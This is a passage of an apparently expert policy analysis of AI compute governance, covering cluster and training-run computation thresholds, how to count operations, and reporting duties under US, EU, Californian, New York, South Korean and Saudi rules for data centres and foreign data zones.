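| Dense precision | One Rubin chip, OP/s | Chips needed for 10^20 | Racks of 72 | Approximate site power |
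|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 348 | 63 MW |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 5,715 | 80 | 14 MW |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2,858 | 40 | 7 MW |

The power column assumes NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt site. By comparison, 50,500 H100s draw about 35 megawatts at their rated maximum of 700 watts each. Epoch AI's allowance for the other parts of the servers raises that to about 64 megawatts before cooling. So at 8 bits the smallest reportable cluster has shrunk from a large industrial site to 80 racks, which would fit in a small part of a modern data centre. Matching the whole 60,000-chip example would take about 6,790 Rubin chips.

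This matters for data zones because a hub under the Saudi draft can be a marked-off part of a larger building. A room that once could have held only a few thousand H100s may now hold a cluster that a government would want to know about.

Rubin also makes it more important that the definition doesn't specify a numerical precision, because NVIDIA sells the chip's 4-bit mode for training as well as inference. A cluster of 4,000 Rubin chips has a capacity of 7 × 10^19 OP/s at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^20 at 4 bits. The 8-bit figure is better if most frontier training is still at 8 bits, but the words "theoretical maximum" in the definition favour the 4-bit figure, and more so as developers adopt 4-bit training. Some clusters would cross the threshold without adding chips if their capacity were measured at 4 bits instead of 8.

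Other projects are large enough to exceed the threshold however their capacity is measured. NVIDIA describes a planned Japanese national cluster with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would reach 1.1 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits and 4.8 × 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits.

### How many clusters are over the threshold

BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies covered the model and cluster thresholds together. It counted companies rather than clusters, and some companies own several clusters. The estimate is imprecise for an agency that had surveyed the industry that January.

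Epoch AI's data allow a more direct count. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak dense 8-bit performance, so the cluster threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents. When BIS proposed its rule on 11 September 2024, two sites in Epoch AI's table were above that threshold: Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, and Colossus 1 in Memphis. By the end of May 2026, 32 sites were.

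Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, should not be among those 32. The table lists it at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but a later copy of Epoch AI's data at Globaia (2026) lists it at 31,885. The site has an estimated 213,211 chips, but they are H20s, a much slower type that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. CoreWeave's site in Norway has fewer than a tenth as many chips, 20,096 of the faster B200 type, but a capacity of 50,773 H100-equivalents. A rule that counted chips would wrongly rank the Zhangbei site above the Norwegian one.

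The Norwegian site is one of at least three that the table leaves out. The others are a Nebius site in New Jersey, whose 22,500 B300 chips equal about 57,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's site in Wuhu, which has reached 97,000 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That makes at least 34 sites over the threshold. The table also lists ten more that were projected to cross it between June and early December 2026, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, at about five times the threshold. Some of those dates have probably slipped. At the capacity projected for mid-November, QTS Cedar Rapids would have been the world's third-largest AI data centre, but it is missing from Epoch AI's latest top five.

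The 34 sites may not contain 34 reportable clusters. A site can have several separate networks, none large enough alone, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that an operator may divide a site among different users and workloads. But renting parts of a cluster to different customers would not reduce its capacity under either definition, so long as the links stay in place. The estimates are also rough, and Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its figures for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The Norwegian site exceeds the threshold by only half a per cent, so it could easily be below it.

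However, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, so the count can't simply be doubled. But a site no longer has to be big to exceed 10^20 OP/s, and Epoch AI finds small sites hardest to spot, so the true number of clusters above the threshold is probably well above 34.

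The number of companies has grown much less than the number of sites, which has risen at least seventeenfold. The sites in this count have ten named chip owners, though the data list no owner for two sites. BIS's range of zero to 15 might therefore still hold today. Several sites are outside the United States, in Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway and China, so the question of which government should be told about a large cluster already arises without any special zone.

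### What a fixed threshold misses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the cluster duty as covering large clusters that developers could use for training runs over the model threshold. In August 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's data had only 1.6 times the threshold capacity, so any cluster that had to be reported was close to the largest in the world. The largest site's capacity has since doubled about every seven months. Colossus 2, the largest site in late November 2026, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 2.9 × 10^21 OP/s, which is 29 times the threshold. If the whole site ran as one cluster at a third of its peak speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in little more than a day.

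A government now learns less from a report that a cluster exceeds 10^20 OP/s than it used to. Reports under the order were also to include each cluster's total computing power, which would let officials identify the largest ones. But officials would still have to sort through a growing number of filings from ordinary commercial data centres.

The capacity threshold also misses slower clusters that could still train a reportable model. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 40 per cent of the threshold capacity, and at a third of its peak it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 88 days. The capacity threshold separates clusters only by how long they would take, so a developer with three months to spare could stay below it. The run threshold is meant to cover such a developer.

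A deeper problem is that better training methods weaken any fixed threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It adds that developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and that fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. One per cent of 10^26 operations is about a month's work for 600 H100s. A cluster threshold low enough to capture that would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

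*Beyond Training* (2026) objects that existing thresholds for training computation do not cover inference, although a model can become more capable when it has more computing power to work through each problem. A cluster threshold does somewhat better because it can cover chips used for inference. If "for AI training" describes what the chips could do, 60,000 H100s that only answer customers' questions are still reportable, because the operator could switch them to training. The words "theoretical maximum" favour this reading. If the phrase instead describes what the operator intends, almost any operator could avoid reporting by declaring a different purpose. Even under the first reading, chips that can only do inference would not count, however many copies of a powerful model they ran.

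The usual answer is to keep revising the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators need the power to do this quickly, and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation threshold without full parliamentary approval. The American order also provided for regular updates. Whether to raise, lower or keep the cluster threshold depends on its purpose. A regulator would now have to raise it to around 1.5 × 10^21 OP/s to keep it at about half the capacity of the largest site, as it was in September 2024. Perhaps five or six of the 34 or more sites above the old threshold would also be above the new one. A cluster just under the new threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two or three days. That may be acceptable if the aim is to follow the few largest projects. If the aim is to know about every machine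 that could quickly train a model at the old run threshold, the cluster threshold should stay where it is. If the concern is what a model can do, better training methods are an argument for lowering it.

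## Counting a training run against a computation threshold

A run threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, so a developer cannot stay below it by training longer on a cluster too small to report.

The European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force with a computation threshold, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American federal proposal of 2024 never took effect, but it defines training more explicitly than the state laws do. The arithmetic is much the same under all five, but they differ more in which stages of training they count and what a developer must do after crossing the threshold.

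### Two ways to total a run

Someone who knows the hardware can use

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time in seconds.

Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data and for each other. Take the 60,000 H100s from the cluster example, training at 16-bit precision with 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform

60,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.38 × 10^19 operations per second.

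At that rate they pass 10^25 operations in about five days and 10^26 in about 49.

The utilisation figure can decide whether a run crosses the threshold. If the same cluster trains for 45 days, it performs 9.2 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation and 1.04 × 10^26 at 45 per cent. An outsider who knew the exact chips and dates but not the utilisation could not tell whether this run exceeded 10^26.

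The peak speed and the utilisation must also refer to the same number precision. The H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the run above uses 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak but only 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40 per cent would give twice the true total. Precision caused a genuine dispute about whether this cluster was over the capacity threshold, but it leaves less room for dispute about a run total, which counts the operations the chips performed rather than the most they could have performed.

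Someone who knows the model rather than the hardware can use

total operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token, so a dense model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which becomes significant when the training texts are very long.

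Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those parameters belong in the formula. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on the same 16.7 trillion tokens. The correct total is about 10^25 operations. Using all two trillion parameters would give 2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high and would wrongly put the run above the American thresholds.

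Each method provides a check on the other. If the 60,000 chips put about four million tokens a second through the dense trillion-parameter model, the second formula gives about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, which matches the 40 per cent utilisation assumed above. A large difference between the two totals often has an innocent explanation. Developers commonly save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, and the second formula leaves out this repeated work. Chip logs also include work lost in crashes. The American texts do not settle whether either kind of operation counts, though a phrase like "trained using" a quantity of computing power fits repeated calculations better than an abandoned attempt.

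In a data zone, the operator will usually have the figures for the first method, and its customer will have those for the second. An operator that only rents out chips may not know how many parameters the customer's model has. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry's draft guidelines of September 2025 allow for such differences by accepting theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs.

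### Which stages of training count

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts many tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers also use an existing model to write synthetic training data for a new one.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for learning from one. Consider a developer that trains a dense model with a trillion parameters in this way:

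| Stage | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| An older model with 500 billion parameters writes synthetic data | 5 trillion generated | 5 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training | 12 trillion learned from | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts | 10 trillion generated | 2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 2 trillion learned from | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Everything together comes to 1.09 × 10^26 operations. No single stage reaches 10^26, so the result depends on what the rule adds up.

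The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together total 1.04 × 10^26 operations, so the model is over the threshold. New York copied this definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

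The federal proposal is less clear. Its definition of training in the Federal Register is broad and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But the threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the proposal defined a run as any process by which a model learns. On a literal reading, pre-training and reinforcement learning are separate runs of 7.2 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 operations, both below the threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report. BIS would probably have objected to that reading, but its case would have been stronger if the proposal had included a sentence like California's.

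The proposal was also wider than the state laws because its threshold applied to a training run for any AI model. As worded, it would have required a notice for a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its introduction describes a narrower aim of covering the general-purpose models that the Biden order called dual-use foundation models.

Which stages are counted matters less under the EU's threshold of 10^25 for a model this big, because pre-training alone exceeds it seven times over. It does matter for smaller models. The EU's count is the widest, since Recital 111 of the AI Act covers all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. South Korea's threshold refers to cumulative computation, which suggests that later stages count too, though it is less clear whether synthetic data generation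 does.

In California, a close case could depend on whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts. If the developer had pre-trained on 11 trillion tokens instead of 12, pre-training and reinforcement learning would total 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Adding the operations the older model used to generate the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26, just over it. The act doesn't mention synthetic data. A state lawyer could argue that other things may count because the list of stages opens with "shall include". The developer could answer that the older model's computation didn't train anything, which seems the more natural reading.

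**Distilled models.** Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a large one, may take only 10^24 operations, although the small model inherits much of what the large one learned. The EU's count for such a model includes the computation used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That summary discusses the lower threshold for being a general-purpose model, but the same reasoning should apply at 10^25. An earlier version of New York's act, from the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model and required the frontier model's computation to have cost more than $100 million. The amended act has neither provision, so more large models qualify, but many distilled ones probably don't.

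**Changes by another company.** Suppose a second company fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model with 4 × 10^24 operations. In California the result is arguably still a frontier model, because the original run counts towards its total. But the act defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The second company has used 4 per cent of that amount, so it could reasonably conclude that the act does not apply to it.

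Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The original took 1.09 × 10^26 operations by the EU's count, so the limit is about 3.6 × 10^25, and the second company is far below it. But if the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original total, the limit for a model of this class is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification exceeds it. Because not knowing the total lowers the limit here, a company working with a secretive developer's model should ask for the number. The test is only indicative, since what matters is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic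 risk.

### What happens when a run crosses the threshold

| Rule | Threshold | What triggers a duty | Who receives the information | Does the place of training matter? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | More than 10^26 | Conducting such a run, or planning one within six months | BIS | No, but the developer must be a covered U.S. person | No |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Crossing the threshold, or expecting to | European Commission | No, but the provider must place the model on the EU market | Yes |
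| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Release, internal risk assessments, safety incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No clause on it | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; Department of Financial Services | It can bring a model within the act, but so can use in New York | No, from 1 January 2027 |
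| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus two other criteria | The developer determines that the system qualifies | Ministry of Science and ICT | No, but the system must affect Korea's market or users | Yes, with most fines deferred |

Of the three laws in force, only the EU's requires a developer to notify the authorities because a training run is large. California and South Korea use their thresholds to determine which developers must publish or submit safety information. Either government could enforce its law properly and still not know where a developer trained its model or how many chips it used.

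#### European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), meaning risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, give its interpretation of them. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

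The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and include its estimate of the computation and the method used, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The two weeks can begin before training does. Developers allocate chips to large runs well in advance, so they can often foresee that a run will cross the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to this planning stage. A developer that has booked the 60,000-chip cluster for seven weeks already knows that the run will pass 10^25, so it should start counting the two weeks then rather than on the fifth day of training.

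The Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. It would therefore still apply to a developer that trained a model in a Saudi hub and sold it in Germany. If the developer kept the model for its own use outside the EU, it would probably not have to notify the Commission, however large the run.

#### California and New York

California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report listing the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The list doesn't include the number of operations, the cluster or its location. A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days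 of discovering them.

The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenues, together with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the Office summaries of any assessments of such risk from using their models internally. These summaries could be the state's only regular source of information about a model that a developer trains in a foreign zone and never releases. A new company with rich investors but little revenue would have neither duty, even after a run of 10^26 operations. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to the larger developers. Because affiliates' revenues count, a large technology company could not avoid the duties or penalties by training through a small subsidiary.

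The Californian act has no clause on the place of training, though general limits on a state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere would still apply. New York's amended act has a scope clause that covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model trained near Riyadh would come under it if offered to customers in Manhattan, but not if nobody in New York developed, deployed or operated it.

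New York comes closer to a registration system. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but again no figure for computation. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed, and it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, so it could conceivably ask for the computation totals of training runs later without a new statute. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, far less than in California.

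Both state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and anyone relying on either state's threshold would need to check for one.

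#### South Korea

The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Crossing 10^26 is not enough to bring a model under the safety duties. The system must also represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights, and all three criteria must hold, as explained by Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. (Eichen gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. This must be a slip, as it would describe a machine a million times faster than the old American cluster threshold.)

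A developer whose model meets the criteria has three months to send the ministry documents on its risk management and incident response system. The three months start when the developer determines that its model qualifies. If a later modification raises the risk, the developer must submit again within a month. Two of the three criteria are matters of judgement, so a developer has some freedom over when, or whether, to decide that its model qualifies.

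The act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, and the larger ones without an address there must appoint a local representative. Eichen mentions no exemption for models trained abroad.

So far the safety duties have had little force. The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a developer that can afford 60,000 H100s. The detailed notice on how to meet the safety duty was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to postpone it until work on revising the act was finished, in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026). The filing deadlines could therefore change. The ministry also planned an amended decree for 21 July 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment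 to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Its reported changes concern other subjects, but a developer close to the threshold should still read the current decree.

### Does a run total still predict what a model can do?

These rules all use computation as a proxy for capability. This made most sense when developers used nearly all their computation for pre-training and improved their models mainly by scaling up that stage. They now use much more of it for reinforcement learning and inference, so critics argue that total computation has become less informative about capability.

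Most of the counts include reinforcement learning, but an operation used for it may not add as much capability as one used for pre-training, or the same kind. The developer in the example used 3.2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. If it used them on programming problems, its model might find software flaws better than a model with twice the total operations and no such training. If the tasks were poor, the model might gain very little, even though the total would be the same.

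Inference is a bigger problem because run thresholds leave most of it out. The trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it works through a problem for a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as many operations and may solve something it could not solve in a short answer, but the training total does not change. Inference counts only where it feeds back into training, as with the attempts in reinforcement learning or, in the EU, synthetic data. If a developer trains a successor on its model's best long answers, part of the successor's ability comes from computation that California probably would not count.

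*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, objects more broadly. It calls the Korean act's computation thresholds blunt and criticises the act for requiring paperwork instead of overseeing how AI systems perform. It is hard to deny that the thresholds are blunt. But a rule based on performance needs a finished model to test, and the tests need skilled people and, for the most dangerous abilities, some secrecy. A developer can estimate a training run's computation in a few minutes by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the number of days they run.

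Defenders of run thresholds usually claim only that they are an easy first filter, which exempts nearly every company that uses AI from further questions and leaves a small group for closer examination. That group is now larger than the drafters expected. In September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Dozens of sites can now perform that many operations within weeks.

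A computation threshold can cover models that pose little risk or miss dangerous ones, and the laws differ in which of these errors they can correct. The EU can correct both, since a provider may contest the presumption and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. South Korea's extra criteria can only remove models from the group, so a dangerous model trained with too little computation stays outside the safety duties. California and New York have no power to designate a model below 10^26 operations, so their legislatures would have to change the definition to cover one.

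California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The Legislature told it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour keeping a computation threshold in some form, since a score on a capability test is unknown before training and hard for outsiders to reproduce without access to the model.

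## Working out who receives the report: guest state, host state, both or neither

A cluster can exceed 10^20 OP/s, and a run can exceed 10^26 operations, without anyone having to report them. A report is due only if a government's rule applies to the company responsible or to the place where the machines are, and the zone agreement has not removed that duty. The steps below determine which states, if any, receive a report. They apply separately to the cluster and the run, because different companies may be responsible for each.

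1. Find the guest state's reporting rule and see whom it binds. If it binds that state's own companies, check where the company that holds the cluster or conducts the run is incorporated. If it binds anyone who operates on the state's territory, check whether it counts a zone abroad as territory.
2. Find the host state's rules on data centres and see whether they would apply to this site if there were no zone.
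3. Read the zone agreement for a clause that exempts the site from those rules or keeps the host's officials from enforcing them.
4. If a developer from a third country trains on the cluster, check that country's rule as well.

In December 2026, nobody owes the American or Saudi government a report on the computing capacity of a real site near Riyadh. The American rule never took effect, the Saudi hub law is apparently still a draft, and no Saudi rule is known to require anyone to report OP/s. A developer that sells its model in Europe may still have to notify the European Commission of the training run. The steps are more useful for judging a future rule, so the rest of this section treats the 2024 American proposal as if it were in force and the Saudi draft as if the Kingdom had enacted it unchanged.

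### Branches, subsidiaries and the guest state's rule

Under the American proposal, an organisation was a "covered U.S. person" if it was organised under US law. The definition of a company in the Federal Register includes academic institutions and research centres, so an American university with a big enough cluster would have had to report it too.

For a company that builds abroad, the most important words in the definition of a covered U.S. person are "including foreign branches". A branch is an office of the same company in another country and has no separate legal existence. A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns, and it exists under the law of the place where it was set up. If a Delaware company opens a branch in Riyadh, the branch's chips belong to the Delaware company. If it instead forms a Saudi subsidiary that buys the chips, they belong to an entity organised under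 Saudi law.

The definition does not mention subsidiaries. Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* reads this as suggesting that they are not covered, and Winston & Strawn's *Commerce prepares for an AI warfare future with quarterly reports* also notes the omission. Covering subsidiaries would have fitted BIS's aim of learning what American industry could supply for national defence, since a parent can usually decide what its subsidiary does with a cluster. BIS may well have had the power to do so, because the Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from "any person". But the narrower reading is better, because the definition begins with "means", which normally signals a complete list, and officials who thought of foreign branches had presumably thought of foreign subsidiaries too.

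It leaves a large gap, because companies often work abroad through subsidiaries, whether for tax reasons, to limit their liability or because the host state requires it. Saudi Arabia would require it for virtual hubs, whose service providers must be incorporated in the Kingdom, according to CMS. No such provider could be a covered U.S. person, even if an American parent owned all of it. The law firms' summaries mention no such requirement for extended hubs, so an American company could apparently choose between a branch and a subsidiary there, and so choose whether to report.

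The parent might still owe a report for what it did itself. The duty would have applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and the proposal defines none of these terms. If the parent's engineers design the network and supervise its installation, the parent is arguably developing a cluster. If it buys the chips and ships them to the subsidiary, it has acquired hardware but perhaps not a cluster, since the machines aren't connected yet. A parent that only supplies money does none of these things.

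Read literally, the definition would require a US citizen who personally conducts a large training run for a Saudi company to notify BIS. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since it counted only companies, not their engineers, when it estimated how many were over the thresholds. It put the number at 15 at most, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

Both law firms describe the rule as covering entities located in the United States, although its location test applies only to individuals. On the firms' reading, a Saudi subsidiary inside an American-law hub would be covered if the hub counted as part of the United States. The hub very probably does not count, because the proposal's list of states and territories contains only places under American sovereignty. An American official who called the hub American soil would also contradict the clause on Saudi sovereignty that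 Pinsent Masons found in the draft hub law.

### What a covered company would have had to file

A covered company's quarterly notices to BIS would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would have covered the next six months, so BIS would first have heard of a long-planned cluster three to six months before the company acquired it.

Suppose a Delaware company's Riyadh branch is due to take over a cluster on 1 September. The January notice covers plans only up to 15 July, so the cluster first appears in the notice of 15 April. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, the company must answer within 30 days, by 31 May. If BIS tells the company on 10 June that an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, until 24 June. If BIS asks for clarification on 1 July, the company has seven days, until 8 July, unless BIS grants an extension. BIS would then have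 a full set of answers nearly eight weeks before the branch took over the cluster.

A training run can start and finish before the next notice is due. The 60,000 H100s in the earlier example need about 49 days for 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A developer that decided on such a run on 18 April and started it two days later would finish on 8 June, but its next notice would not be due until 15 July. The proposal's introduction covers activities that took place during the quarter as well as planned ones, so the developer would still have to report the run, but would do so five weeks after it ended.

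The proposed regulation oddly omits the location of a cluster. The topics that BIS's questions had to cover mostly concern models, and they include neither a cluster's location nor its computing power. Both appear only in the introduction, where BIS repeats the terms of the 2023 order. BIS would surely have asked about them, since its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. A state that cares about zones abroad would do better to require the location in the first notice, which might otherwise be one line saying that the company plans to acquire a cluster.

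It is also unclear how long a company would have had to go on reporting a cluster it already had. The 2023 order covered anyone who "possesses" a cluster, while the proposed regulation refers to "coming into possession" of one, which is a single event. On a literal reading, the Delaware company would report the acquisition in its notice of 15 October and nothing more about that cluster, even while it ran at full speed. The company would then have to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities" for each of the next seven quarters, the last on 15 July almost two years later, after which it could stop filing. A training run over the threshold, or the acquisition of another cluster, would restart the process. BIS may have meant something stricter, because it writes in the introduction that companies would file for as long as they meet the reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether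 keeping a cluster meets them.

BIS would have kept the answers confidential, because the Defense Production Act bars publishing or disclosing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. So the Saudi government could not expect a copy, even of a report about machines on its territory.

### What Saudi Arabia already asks of data centres

A host state has a simpler basis for a reporting duty, because the building is on its territory. Saudi Arabia has no known rule about AI clusters, but it requires many data-centre companies to register under CST's *Provision of Data Centers Services Regulation* (2023).

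Abbas explains in *Dawn of the Data Centres* that the regulation applies to companies that own or rent all or part of a data centre in the Kingdom, control it, and offer data-centre services to others. They must register each site separately. Registration is free and lasts three years. A site still under construction goes into a "Qualifying" category, so CST should know about it before it opens. A finished site is "Limited", "Standard" or "Advanced", depending mainly on its certified construction tier, a grade for how well it can withstand failures.

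CST opens the Limited category only to existing data centres, so a new AI data centre that serves customers would have to qualify as Standard or Advanced. Both categories require plans for reducing energy consumption, carbon emissions and electronic waste. An official might get a rough idea of the site's size from the energy plan, but CST's description of the scheme includes no requirement to report the number of chips or their speed.

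The registration requirement covers only services provided to others, and this limit matters more for AI. A company that trains only its own models, on its own chips and in its own building, serves nobody else, so it seems that it would not have to register the building, however large the cluster. The same would be true in an ordinary Saudi data centre as in a hub.

Renting out computing time also doesn't fit the regulation neatly, because the regulation was written for services that provide space, power and cooling for customers' equipment. A company that rents out its own chips is a cloud provider. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, cloud providers that control their data centre or its critical infrastructure must register under separate rules, and the boundary between the two kinds of provider is unclear. A company that rents out a large cluster might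 need both registrations.

CST may already have the power to ask for more. The first draft of the regulation, *Data Centers Regulation*, which CST issued under its former name, CITC, would have required registered providers to supply "any reports or information requested" and would have let the regulator send inspectors or appoint an independent auditor. If the final text kept these clauses, CST could ask every registered provider for its capacity in OP/s without any new law. The evidence that it did is mixed. The final text kept the clause just before the one on reports, which puts customer contracts under Saudi law, but Abbas describes the providers' duties in some detail and mentions neither inspections nor reports on request. Anyone assessing a real site would need to check for both in the Arabic text, which would have prevailed over the English under the draft.

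### The EU's energy reports

The European Union has a reporting duty based on where a data centre is located. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to operators of data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. They must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* lists three conditions: the company operates a data centre, the data centre is in Ireland, and it reaches 500 kilowatts. None of these concerns the operator's nationality, so they would apply equally to an American company's branch and its Irish subsidiary.

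Five hundred kilowatts can power only about 400 H100s with their servers, which together have less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity in the old American cluster threshold. Even with 2026 Rubin chips, a cluster that just reached 10^20 OP/s at 8-bit precision would need more than 20 times as much power. Every cluster that the American rule was meant to find would therefore have to appear somewhere in the European reports if it were in the EU.

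A cluster above the OP/s threshold is hard to recognise from what operators report. They report the site's owner, operator, location, floor area, installed power and energy use. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the industry association EUDCA, also lists indicators on computing equipment and data traffic. But the reporting threshold is in kilowatts, and power converts poorly into OP/s. A site that reports 14 megawatts might hold 11,000 H100s, with about a fifth of the OP/s threshold, or enough Rubin chips to exceed it. It might also hold only ordinary servers and no AI chips.

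The yearly figures also hide sudden growth. If installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. Take a data centre with 2 megawatts of equipment that adds a 14-megawatt cluster on 1 October. Its average for the year is

2 + 14 × (92 ÷ 365) ≈ 5.5 megawatts,

although it has 16 megawatts by December. The operator need not report even the average until the following May, seven and a half months after it switched the cluster on. That is tolerable for a scheme about energy efficiency, but a government that wants to hear about a training run before it ends would need something faster.

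In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own machines, the company that runs the building reports to the European database and its customers do not. If an American company's branch put a cluster into such a building in Ireland, the American company would report the cluster to BIS under the 2024 proposal, while the Irish operator would report the building to the European database. The two reports would cover the same chips in different units. Officials would have to match them by location, and neither side could readily do so, because the Commission and the member states must also keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

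The Commission published a revised draft of its planned rating scheme on 2 July 2026. The scheme would make some of this information public. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each data centre over 500 kilowatts would get a public label from A to G for its use of power and water, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. When the draft was published, the member states and the European Parliament still had to scrutinise it. The grades would show how efficiently a site runs rather than how much computing it contains, so a small site and a vast one could both get an A.

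### Whether immunity blocks a host's duty

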